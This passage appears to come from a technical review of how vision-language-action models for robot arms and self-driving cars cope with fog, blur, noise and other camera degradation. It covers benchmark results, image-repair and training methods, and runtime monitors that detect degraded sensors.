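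The StableVLA paper gives its model's advantage over VLA-Adapter as 31.7 percentage points in one place and 20.4 in another. Both figures agree with its results. The first is the difference in the pick-and-place task, where VLA-Adapter lost an average of 49.2 points under corruption and StableVLA lost 17.5. The second is the mean difference over all four tasks.

Both figures measure how far each policy fell from its own clean score, which can flatter a policy that starts low. Subtracting the average losses from the clean scores gives the success that remained, in per cent:

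| Task | π0.5, clean → corrupted | VLA-Adapter, clean → corrupted | StableVLA, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 → 70 | 80 → 31 | 80 → 63 |
| Throw a basketball | 80 → 44 | 60 → 22 | 60 → 42 |
| Pour water | 70 → 40 | 40 → 15 | 40 → 28 |
| Pack a doll | 80 → 38 | 50 → 18 | 60 → 46 |

StableVLA did better than VLA-Adapter on every task. Its success rate fell by fewer points than π0.5's, but π0.5 still succeeded more often on three of the four tasks, with a lead of only about two points on one of them.

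Noise did more harm than blur on the real robot, whereas blur did more harm on long simulated tasks. On the real robot, π0.5 lost at least 60 points on every task under noise and 17 to 33 under defocus blur, even though the blur was at higher severity levels. Image resolution may explain the difference, since a filter that blurs a fixed number of pixels removes less detail from a larger image. The simulated ranking of corruptions may not hold for another robot and camera.

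### Repairing the image before the policy sees it

In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) left the policy unchanged and added a second network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), that repairs damaged images before they reach the policy.

To train it, they recorded one successful run of each benchmark task with clean images and added artificial damage to the frames. CRT learned to reproduce the clean originals by minimising

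10 × pixel error + 1 × structural error + 0.05 × realism penalty

The structural error measures differences in brightness, contrast and structure. The realism penalty comes from another network that learns to distinguish repaired images from real ones, and the penalty falls as the repairs become more convincing.

Success rates on LIBERO's long tasks, in per cent, were:

| Image | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
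|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square over the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

CRT helped π0.5 most when something covered part of the image. It made π0.5 perform worse under noise, which the policy already handled well. SmolVLA lost 10 points on clean images with CRT, but on another benchmark, Meta-World, CRT helped it under every corruption. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest turning CRT on only when the system detects corruption. They tested CRT only in simulation, on the same tasks that supplied its training images.

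The black square shows why a repaired image can be dangerous. It covers the main working area, and no processing of that frame can recover what is behind it, so CRT must fill the gap using the surrounding pixels and what it learned from the training frames. This works when the scene closely matches those frames. But if a person's hand is behind the square, CRT may paint an empty table there, because its training runs contained no people. The realism penalty also encourages CRT to produce an image that looks undamaged. The experiment measured only task success, so it doesn't show how often CRT invents or removes objects.

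A false repair can also defeat later safeguards. If the repair removes a hand from the image, a safety filter that uses the repaired image won't avoid the hand, and a monitor that checks that image for blur or missing areas won't detect a problem. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the monitor on the original image and treating any filled-in region as unknown in safety checks. The policy could still use the repaired image for its task.

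### Training against disturbances

Guo and colleagues trained the policy itself to tolerate disturbances. Their method, RobustVLA, builds on π0.

Part of the training prepares the policy for errors in its own actions. The algorithm looks for the small change to the demonstrated action that most increases the training error. The policy then trains on both the original and altered actions.

The other part deals with inputs such as noisy images and reworded instructions. It disturbs the input but keeps the demonstrated action as the correct answer, since the physical scene is the same. At each step, the algorithm picks the disturbance i with the highest value of

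rᵢ + α·√(log n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the extra error that disturbance i causes, n is the number of training steps so far, nᵢ is how many times the algorithm has picked disturbance i, and α sets the weight given to rarely picked disturbances. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful disturbances but still returns to the others.

RobustVLA raised average success across 17 disturbances on LIBERO from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without disturbances fell by only half a percentage point. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels and from 51.4% to 93.8% with Gaussian noise. Choosing the input disturbances at random, without the other parts of the method, gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than the original policy. On a real arm, after 100 demonstrations, RobustVLA succeeded in 95.0% of disturbed trials of one task, compared with 65.0% for π0.

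The largest gains came on the types of disturbance included in training. Against sudden pushes on the arm, which were not included, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) found a similar limit in a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on disturbed images. That version coped better with a moved or turned camera, but hardly any better with faults that leave the image unchanged, such as an error in the direction the arm moves when it carries out a command.

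Taking the same action under every disturbance can also make a policy less safe. A demonstrator who moved quickly past a glass could see it clearly. A policy that learns to repeat that movement when its camera image is nearly useless will succeed more often in the benchmark, but slowing down may be safer in a real kitchen.

Lee and colleagues' method adapts the policy during the task. VLAs that plan several actions at once often carry out only the first few before planning again. When the image changes suddenly, the method adjusts the policy so that its new plan agrees with the unused part of the old one. On long tasks with corrupted images, average success rose from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. On a real robot, average task progress rose from 0.49 to 0.61 in tests that included switching off the lights and covering a camera. The method raises a similar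 concern, however, because the old plan can't account for a person who arrives after the camera fails.

### Success and safety are different measurements

The experiments so far counted completed tasks, so an arm that delivered a cup after hitting someone's hand would score higher than one that missed the cup and stopped harmlessly in mid-air.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects. Its safety score, like the function h in the wall example, is the remaining margin to a limit, so a negative score is a violation. A small positive score also adds to a running penalty, so a policy that lingers near a hot pan accumulates a larger penalty than one that keeps well away. The scoring uses true positions from the simulator rather than the robot's camera images.

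The outcomes, in per cent of episodes, were:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

OpenVLA-OFT broke a safety limit in one in eight of its successes and about three in ten of its failures. ACT, an older and smaller policy, did so in more than a third of its successes and more than half of its failures.

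Lyu and colleagues degraded what five policies saw without changing the physical scene. They altered the lighting, then the appearance of surfaces, then the viewpoint and visibility, and finally added a patch designed to mislead the policy, with each level building on the previous ones. The safety cost rose earlier and more sharply than when they reworded the instructions. It rose before safe success had fully collapsed, so a robot with poor vision can take more risks while still completing some tasks safely. Changes to the physical layout, such as extra hazards and tighter gaps, did even more harm.

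This is the most direct evidence here that degraded vision makes manipulation less safe, but the tests covered only ten scenarios and didn't include fog or blur. The misleading patch is also an attack rather than a natural degradation. The published cost curves combine successful and failed episodes, so it's unclear which became more dangerous.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe successes are also common with clean images. Their benchmark, *SafeVLA-Bench*, is separate from the SafeVLA training method. They checked 24 policies on ordinary LIBERO tasks and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The safety limits included 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement for an object not involved in the task, and 15° of tilt for an object in the gripper. They applied each limit only where it made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

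Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes but broke a safety limit in 18% to 28% of them. OpenVLA's success rate was 27 percentage points lower than π0.5's, but both stayed within the limits in about 77% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

These percentages depend on the chosen limits. Nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as a violation, but it would rarely hurt anyone. In one kitchen task, every success by every policy broke a limit, which may mean that the task or the limit needs changing. Simulated contact forces are also imprecise. Even so, a small test on a real arm used video to check for two kinds of violation and found that 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

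Better policies were generally safer in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, but Fan and colleagues found only a weak link among policies tested on the same set of tasks. In one group of five kitchen policies in the second benchmark, success ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe episodes stayed close to 50%. Fan and colleagues tested many more policies, while Lyu and colleagues designed their scenarios around hazards, where skilled movement may matter more. Fan and colleagues also trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones. This raised the share of safe episodes on the Spatial suite from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell by less than one percentage point.

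A lower success rate under blur doesn't directly show how many accidents to expect, because successful episodes can be unsafe and failed ones can be safe. Across a large set of Fan and colleagues' clean-image tests, 22% of successes and 58% of failures broke a safety limit. If those rates also held under blur, π0.5's fall from 92.0% to 47.7% success on long tasks would raise the share of unsafe episodes from about 25% to 41%. In π0.5's own LIBERO results, about 22% of successes and 29% of failures were unsafe, and with those rates the share would rise only from 23% to 26%. The 29% comes from fewer than 30 failures, and both calculations are valid only if blur makes neither successes nor failures more dangerous. Testing that would require running the safety checks on episodes with corrupted images.

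## How driving models reason and plan with degraded cameras

Some driving VLAs write a short explanation alongside the path they plan, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. If fog hides that vehicle, the explanation may change, and a monitor could treat the change as a warning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested this idea on Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, where both work. The model takes several camera views and the car's recent motion, and outputs an explanation and a path of 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

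They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with the original images and then with eight artificial disturbances. Their measure of error was the average distance between the planned waypoints and the path that the recorded car took. With clean images the error was 2.00 m, compared with 6.32 m for a simple prediction that the car would continue straight ahead at the same speed. Six of the disturbances had these effects:

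| Disturbance | Added error | Explanations changed | Plans that moved by more than "5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m) | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Darkened image | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightened image | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Mild noise | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Heavy noise | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Heavy fog barely raised the average error, but it changed a third of the explanations and moved almost half of the plans. A plan can shift from slightly too slow to slightly too fast, or from one side of the recorded path to the other, without its error growing. The error rose most in scenes where the car had to obey a stop signal (by up to 0.36 m) or follow another vehicle (by up to 0.34 m).

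The test was open-loop, so the model planned from each recorded scene but its plan never moved the car. The test therefore can't show whether a small error would grow or end in a collision. Path error can also stay nearly the same when a model becomes less robust. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), leaving out one kind of camera augmentation during training hardly changed the open-loop path error but led to 5.7 times as many "static infractions" in closed-loop driving, where the plans did move the car.

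### What a deviation of 21.8 m means

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also compared the model's plan from each disturbed image with its plan from the clean image of the same scene. Their main finding is that the plan moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed (21.8 m on average) as when it stayed the same (4.1 m).

These figures aren't distances on the road. The formula takes the norm of the difference between two whole paths:

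D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Here d₁ to d₆₄ are the distances between matching waypoints. If the paths were the same distance apart at every waypoint, D would be eight times that distance, because √64 = 8. The distance at each waypoint would then be about 2.7 m for D = 21.8 m and about 0.5 m for D = 4.1 m.

The error figures confirm that D can't be an average distance per waypoint. D averages about 10 m over all disturbed scenes. But the clean and disturbed plans each averaged 2.0 to 2.3 m from the recorded path, so they can't average more than about 4.3 m apart.

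Two plans for the same scene usually start together and drift apart. If the gap grows steadily, a D of 21.8 m means they end about 4.7 m apart after 6.4 seconds. A gap of that size is still enough to put a car in the wrong lane or into the back of the vehicle ahead. The ratio of 5.3 is the same on either reading.

The 5 m limit in the table corresponds to a deviation of about 0.6 m at each waypoint, or one that grows to 1.1 m by the last waypoint. The paper describes deviations above this limit as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds", but many of them would keep the car well within its lane.

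### Changed explanations as an alarm

To test the warning signal, Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted every changed explanation as an alarm and every plan with a D above 5 m as unsafe.

| Disturbance | Unsafe plans caught | False alarms among other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Mild noise | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Heavy noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |

In heavy fog, about 940 of the 1,996 plans were unsafe by this definition. The alarm caught roughly 570 of them, missed 380 and went off needlessly about 110 times. It worked best under mild disturbances, which did the least harm. The definition of "unsafe" is also questionable, because a plan that sensibly slows down for fog may differ from the clean plan by more than the limit.

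A more basic problem is that the alarm requires the explanation from a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and don't claim to have a monitor that could run in a car. They suggest comparing explanations from consecutive frames, or training a small classifier to predict from the explanation alone whether the deviation will be large, but they tested neither.

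A monitor that compared explanations across successive frames could raise false alarms and miss real errors. Explanations ought to change when a traffic light turns red, so the monitor would have to distinguish a change in the scene from a change in image quality. In steady fog, the model might also give the same wrong explanation every time. In one of the paper's examples, heavy noise changed an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead into one to stay in lane because "no critical agent needs attention". If the model kept repeating the second explanation, the monitor would detect no change and raise no alarm. The wording wouldn't reveal the error either, since the model's explanations were worded just as confidently with corrupted images as with clean ones.

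An explanation counts as changed if even one word differs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose this criterion because a standard similarity score can rate two explanations as close even when they call for different driving. They report that 98.9% of the changes involved an action word or a reference to an object. But exact matching predicted the size of the deviation no better than the similarity score, with absolute correlations of 0.53 and 0.54.

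Chance may also explain some of the changes. The model picks its words partly at random, and although both runs used the same random seed, a tiny difference in the image can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. Mild noise changed 18.1% of explanations without a detectable rise in error. The paper doesn't report running clean images with several seeds, which would show how often explanations change when the images aren't degraded.

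Inference was also too slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor when the plan covers only 6.4 seconds. A car at 15 m/s would travel 120 to 225 m before the explanation was ready.

### Whether written reasoning improves the plan

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran the model with a limit of one word fragment of text, which in effect switched off the explanation. These were the average errors:

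| Images | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.01 m | 2.31 m |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 2.34 m |
| Heavy noise | 2.23 m | 2.53 m |

Over all conditions, the error was 11.8% lower with explanations. Heavy noise added 0.22 m to the error with or without them, and heavy fog added slightly more with explanations (0.08 m) than without (0.03 m). The reasoning seems to improve the plan in general without making it more resistant to fog.

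It's also unclear how much the content of the explanation matters. Cutting the text short removes computation as well as reasoning, and may put the model in a situation unlike its training. A control with meaningless text of the same length would help separate these effects, as the paper notes.

### Plausible answers without a usable image

If a model could have written an explanation without seeing the image, the explanation is poor evidence of what the model can see. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about driving scenes, covering what objects are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. The twelve vision-language models they tested answer questions in words, and most don't drive. Each model answered with clean images, with 15 types of corruption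 and with no visible image.

GPT-4o's answers about planning scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted images and 73.2 with no images. Another language model scored them, so fluent writing may have raised the scores. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. On those about the movement of objects, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black images.

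Models could guess some answers from the questions alone, which named the camera and the object's position in the image. For example, a model could guess that a car at the edge of the view was turning. Many driving datasets also consist mostly of cars going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers to make guessing less effective, but one model still answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

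Some models did use the image. The larger version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% accuracy when the image was black, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 17.5%. People's accuracy also dropped clearly with corrupted images, which confirms that the corruption removed useful information. A stable score under corruption may therefore mean that the model wasn't using the image in the first place.

The models could often recognise corruption when asked about it. The smaller Qwen2-VL identified the type of weather corruption in 76.7% of cases, but the type of sensor failure in only 22.8%. Some models replied that they couldn't tell what an object was doing when the question mentioned the corruption, but they rarely did so otherwise. A driving system could check image quality by querying the model separately, although its developers would also need to measure how often the model reports a fault in a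 clean image. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### When the degradation hides the hazard

The most important safety question is whether the car slows down when it can't see. Guo and Song (2026) tested this in *Hidden Hazards* by placing a patch of glare or dirt over a road user in the car's path, then moving the same patch to the far side of the image at the same height. Both versions degrade the image equally, but only the first hides the road user.

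AutoVLA's plans led to a collision in 16.1% of 688 scenes with clean images, 16.9% with dirt off to the side and 20.9% with dirt over the hazard. In 92% of the scenes where the plan led to a collision only when the hazard was hidden, it went farther than the plan made from clean images, by 5.4 m on average. Impromptu-VLA's plans also went farther when the hazard was hidden. Qwen-Drive slowed down instead, and its collision rate hardly changed by day. On real night recordings it slowed down less, and hiding the hazard raised its collision rate by 9 percentage points.

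Clean earlier frames greatly reduced the effect of glare on AutoVLA. Severe glare over the hazard raised the model's collision rate to 20.9% when it affected all four input frames, but only to 16.6% when it affected just the latest one.

The results for fog are inconsistent. Fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in the main test, the largest effect on any of the models, but didn't raise it on a second set of 599 scenes. The tests were open-loop, and the other road users followed their recorded paths. The median speed in the main set was only 1.9 m/s, so the rates are weak evidence about fast roads.

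*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared more models on 12,146 scenes. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a four-second plan avoids collisions, stays on the road, makes progress and keeps the ride comfortable.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 59.2 | 56.9 |

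The four models scored within 1.5 points of each other on clean images but almost 30 points apart in fog, so clean scores are a poor basis for choosing a model for bad weather. Qwen-Drive lost the least in this study, but in Guo and Song's main test fog harmed it more than it harmed AutoVLA. The two studies used different scenes, scoring methods and types of artificial fog, so both rankings might not hold on a real foggy road.

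### Cleaning the image or training on bad ones

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard image filters on Alpamayo R1, including blurring and JPEG compression. The best reduced D by an average of 0.7 m from a starting point of about 22 m, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The filters reduced D by 9.8 m in scenes where it had been above 30 m and increased it by 7.9 m where it had been below 10 m. Some of that pattern is probably regression to the mean, since extreme values tend to be less extreme on a second measurement.

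Guo and Song's repair uses an older image instead. It compares each new frame with the last clean one to find areas that have turned white or lost their texture. It fills these areas from the older frame if they cover up to a quarter of the image, and otherwise usually substitutes the whole older frame. For fog, which may leave no recent clean frame, their final version uses a haze-removal filter. On the second set of scenes, with dirt over the hazard, this version lowered the collision rate from 25.6% to 21.5% for AutoVLA and from 13.4% to 7.3% for Qwen-Drive.

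This method fills the missing part of the image from an older frame, so it shows something that was really there, whereas a network would invent the content. But in the tests the older frame was at least two seconds old, so it wouldn't show a child who stepped into the road a second ago. A car at 15 m/s travels 30 m in those two seconds.

Another option is to train on degraded images. In *GWMDriveVLA*, adding blurred and darkened images to the imitation stage of training cut the average drop in score under those two corruptions from 2.20 points to 0.38, without lowering the score on clean images. The benefit carried over only weakly to fog, where the model trained this way scored 89.1 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 88.4 for one trained on clean images. The reinforcement learning also undid some of the gain, partly because the model kept making progress through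 blurred scenes with smaller safety margins.

### Adapting the model while it drives

A car can't train in advance for every kind of weather. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during the drive, without labelled data. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, developed a method that works in four steps at each new frame:

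1. It measures how undecided the perception outputs are. For a detection with confidence q, the measure is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5.
2. It checks where the model, one frame earlier, predicted that the car would be now, and compares this with the car's measured position.
3. It adjusts a few scaling parameters to reduce both quantities, and keeps them close to their recent average.
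4. It keeps the adjustment only if the position error from step 2 has fallen.

The adjustable parameters make up about 0.01% of the model on average, based on the paper's counts, although its text gives 0.11%. Adaptation took about 20 milliseconds per frame.

Across six driving networks in the most severe artificial fog, the method recovered an average of 57.6% of the added path error and 23.3% of the added collisions. The percentages hide large differences in scale, as five of the networks show:

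| Model | Path error in metres: clean → fog → adapted | Collisions: clean → fog → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 → 5.77 → 3.78 | 1.61% → 5.38% → 3.15% |
| UniAD | 0.94 → 1.03 → 1.00 | 0.29% → 0.32% → 0.31% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 → 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.07% → 0.12% → 0.11% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 → 0.62 → 0.58 | 0.08% → 0.12% → 0.12% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 → 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.18% → 0.36% → 0.35% |

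ST-P3 improved substantially. CoIRL-AD recovered 91% of its path error, but this was only about one centimetre, and its collision rate stayed at almost double the rate with clean camera images.

The correction would probably help less on the road. In these recordings a human driver controlled the car, so the measured position in step 2 shows the model how a competent person drove through the fog. A car that drives itself would compare its predictions with the results of its own plans. If it failed to see an obstacle and drove towards it as planned, the prediction would match the measured position and the model would get no correction.

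Step 1 is risky too, because reducing indecision pushes any confidence below 0.5 towards zero. The model could then miss a pedestrian it had detected with 0.3 confidence. Step 1 also makes the model look more certain, which could keep a monitor that relies on the model's uncertainty from raising an alarm. Fang and colleagues recognise that the model can become confidently wrong, and they added the position check partly for this reason.

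There were also closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, with heavy noise instead of fog. The overall driving score rose for all five models. The share of routes with a collision fell from 70% to 40% for one model and by 10 percentage points for two others, but stayed at 70% and 80% for the remaining two. Where several configurations were tried, the reported results come from the one with the best score, which makes the gains look larger than a user should expect.

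The method also depends on knowing the car's position and heading accurately. When images had motion blur and the car's location data had typical errors of 4 m in position and 10° in heading, adaptation no longer reduced UniAD's path error. In another test, with noisy images, adaptation did not improve three models during the first five frames of a scene, so it may come too late for a car that suddenly drives into a fog bank.

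## Detecting a degraded sensor and relying on the others

Fog leaves traces in a car's raw sensor data, so the car can slow down before its driving policy makes a mistake. A runtime monitor can check for these traces without examining the policy. It therefore works with any policy, but it can't determine whether a particular defect in the data will change what the policy does.

The main checks on the input differ in the faults they can detect:

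| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor self-diagnosis (voltage, temperature, lost data) | A dead camera or a broken cable | Fog, mud on the lens, a camera knocked out of line |
| Image-quality classifier (sharpness, contrast, exposure) | Blur, glare, thick fog, large stains | A sharp image that is old or places objects wrongly |
| Visibility estimate | Fog or heavy rain around the vehicle | Most hardware faults, and fog farther ahead |
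| Timestamps and repeated frames | Late or frozen images | An old image with a new timestamp |
| Agreement between sensors | A fault in one sensor, including miscalibration | An object that every sensor misses |
| Agreement between commanded and observed motion | Frozen or late images, slipping wheels | Most faults while the robot stands still, and haze over an image that moves normally |

In Xie and colleagues' tests, a small vision-language model recognised weather more easily than sensor faults, and other image classifiers may do the same. Classifiers can also confuse a plain scene with a sensor fault, since a white wall has as little detail as a badly blurred image.

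If the software timestamps an image when it arrives at the computer instead of when the shutter closes, the timestamp won't show any delay between the two.

### Waymo's measurement of fog

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, measures fog with the sensors its cars already use for driving. Its 2022 blog post *What’s in the forecast* outlines the method. Meteorologists have long studied clouds and fog with laser instruments. Waymo's engineers applied a similar approach to data from the cars' sensors and combined it with readings from dedicated visibility sensors, which supplied the correct values. Each car can then estimate in real time the type of weather, such as fog or rain, and its intensity.

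Fog impairs the sensors used to measure it. This method can avoid part of that problem because the lidar echoes from the droplets get stronger as the fog thickens. The post gives no error rate, so it's unclear how often the estimate is wrong.

Waymo's *A fog blog* expresses visibility as meteorological optical range, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. It describes a range of 500 m as very foggy and says that 1,300 m doesn't look foggy at all. By the contrast law for fog, an object 100 m away keeps about 55% of its contrast when the range is 500 m and 79% when it is 1,300 m. Fog that looks thick to a person may therefore leave a camera enough contrast at city distances.

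Waymo also combined the cars' readings into a fog map of San Francisco. Most weather stations are at airports, where the weather can differ from that in a neighbourhood a few miles away. The cars also detected drizzle that the local weather radar missed. Waymo used the measurements to make its simulations more realistic, define its operational design domain and decide where and when to offer rides.

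Waymo's cars still collect weather data in this way. According to the company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), they also distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road, and adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect less grip. Automatic cleaning and heating keep the sensors clear. Waymo (2026) adds that in its newest cars, lidar and radar compensate when a camera's view is limited. These cars have fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation, so one dirty lens may block a larger part of the camera view.

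Measuring visibility doesn't cover every danger in a storm. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Waymo paused its San Francisco service for a time, and later that month it paused rides across the Bay Area before a storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the second pause to storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, all information from outside the cars.

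### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of a car's camera frames are degraded. A monitor catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the clean ones. In 10,000 frames, it behaves as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 degraded frames | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 clean frames | 198 | 9,702 |

The monitor classifies 98% of all frames correctly, but only 95 of its 293 alarms (about 32%) are correct. At ten frames per second, it would raise a false alarm roughly every five seconds. A car that braked each time would be unusable, and the braking could cause rear-end collisions.

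Designers therefore raise the threshold for an alarm. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 80%, about 80% of alarms would be correct. But the monitor would miss 20 of the 100 degraded frames instead of 5. The missed frames would be those with the weakest signs of degradation, and they aren't necessarily the least dangerous.

The share of correct alarms also depends on the weather. If 30% of frames are degraded, as they might be on a foggy morning, 95% of the original monitor's alarms are correct. A car could use a lower threshold when a forecast or a fog map makes degradation likely, and a higher one on a clear day.

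Another remedy is for the car to respond only after three alarms in a row. If errors on successive frames are independent, the chance of a false response falls from 2% for one clean frame to 0.0008% for three. Three degraded frames still trigger a response 86% of the time, and if fog persists, the monitor has many more chances to detect it. In practice the errors aren't independent, so the improvement is smaller. A white wall that causes one false alarm will probably keep causing them for as long as it stays in view.

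Averaging also delays the response. At ten frames per second, the third alarm comes 0.2 s after the first, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m in that time. If the system averaged over a full second, the car would travel 15 m. A flash of glare that lasts two frames would never trigger a response, even though it could affect a whole sequence of movements in a VLA that plans several actions from each image.

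### Comparing the image with the robot's movement

A robot arm has accurate sensors in its joints, so software can calculate where the gripper should appear in the camera image. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, used this to detect bad images without changing the policy. Their monitor works in five steps:

1. It calculates from the joint angles where the gripper should be in each image and where it is about to move.
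2. It locates the gripper in the image and compares the two positions and movements.
3. It checks the timestamps, looks for repeated frames and estimates how far the image lags behind the arm.
4. It combines these results into a risk score, which blends the current reading with a running average of earlier ones.
5. It identifies the likely type of disturbance and chooses a response. It can correct the image, reduce the movement, replan sooner or stop.

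They tested it with the π0 policy in simulation, using 2,000 LIBERO episodes for each condition. In one test, the images from both cameras were three frames late. In another, a semi-transparent checkered pattern covered part of each image. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Clean images | Late images | Pattern over part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0 | 76.2 | 49.3 |
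| Pause when images are old or repeated | 93.1 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Always replan sooner | 91.7 | 70.7 | 32.4 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 |

The simple timestamp rule detected the delay but stopped every task, because every image was late. ActFovea instead shifted the late image towards the gripper's calculated position. ActFovea's success rate on clean images didn't fall, so any false alarms rarely made a task fail.

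Choosing the right remedy depends on correctly identifying the disturbance. When Yu and colleagues disabled the step that does this, the success rate with the checkered pattern fell to 41.7%, lower than that of π0 without any monitor.

To remove the pattern, ActFovea estimates its colours Q and its opacity α from the last clean image and the first covered one. It then recovers the original pixel X from the observed pixel P:

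X = (P − αQ) / (1 − α)

The method works because a semi-transparent pattern lets some of the scene through. For opaque mud, α is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The method also needs a clean image from the start of the task, and a robot that starts work with a dirty lens doesn't have one.

In another test, both cameras froze on a single frame. ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 episodes, after an average of two more small actions. Without its stopping mechanism, the arm carried out about 259 actions after the monitor detected the fault. The simple timestamp rule held the arm still in about 97% of its decisions, but the paper classes every one of its episodes as an "unprotected failure" because the rule never formally ended the task. The failure rates of 100% for the rule and 0% for ActFovea therefore exaggerate the difference in danger.

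Once ActFovea stops for a frozen image, it doesn't restart until it has received enough fresh frames. This keeps the arm from jerking between stopping and moving, but it lengthens the pause after a false alarm.

The experiments didn't include fog, blur or a real camera. On real hardware, an error in the camera's calibrated position would make the gripper appear in the wrong place even in a perfect image. The motion check also mainly covers the robot's own movement. If glare hid a person's hand while the gripper moved through the image as expected, the check wouldn't detect the problem.

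### Comparing two perception systems

Cars can compare what their different sensors detect. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with several AI perception models and a simpler backup that doesn't use AI. The backup groups lidar points that are close together and classifies each group by size and shape, treating a box as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian.

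One monitor compares the AI models' estimates of each object's class, distance and size. It checks only objects within a zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. It raises an alarm when the estimates differ by more than a limit set by a hazard analysis. Ignoring objects outside the zone reduces false alarms, because sensors with different ranges often give different results for distant objects that don't matter yet.

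A second monitor checks camera images for scenes unlike the training data. When it detects one, the car should switch from the AI models to the backup.

Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one trial, they put a box with a picture of a car on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, but the lidar model didn't recognise a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In another, a person lying on the road triggered the second monitor, and the car stopped. After they retrained the perception model on that scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

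These trials show that the monitors can run on a real car, but they don't provide detection or false-alarm rates. Neither trial involved bad weather or a faulty sensor. The first compared two AI models, and the automatic switch to the non-AI backup hasn't been validated. That backup may also have trouble detecting the person lying down in the second trial, since a person in that position doesn't look like an upright cylinder.

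Aslam and colleagues recognise that a disagreement doesn't show which system is right. Their design excludes a model that the majority contradicts, but the test car had only two models, so there was no majority when they disagreed. Stopping for the box was correct because it did block the road. If the camera had been reacting to glare on an empty road, the same rule would have stopped the car unnecessarily.

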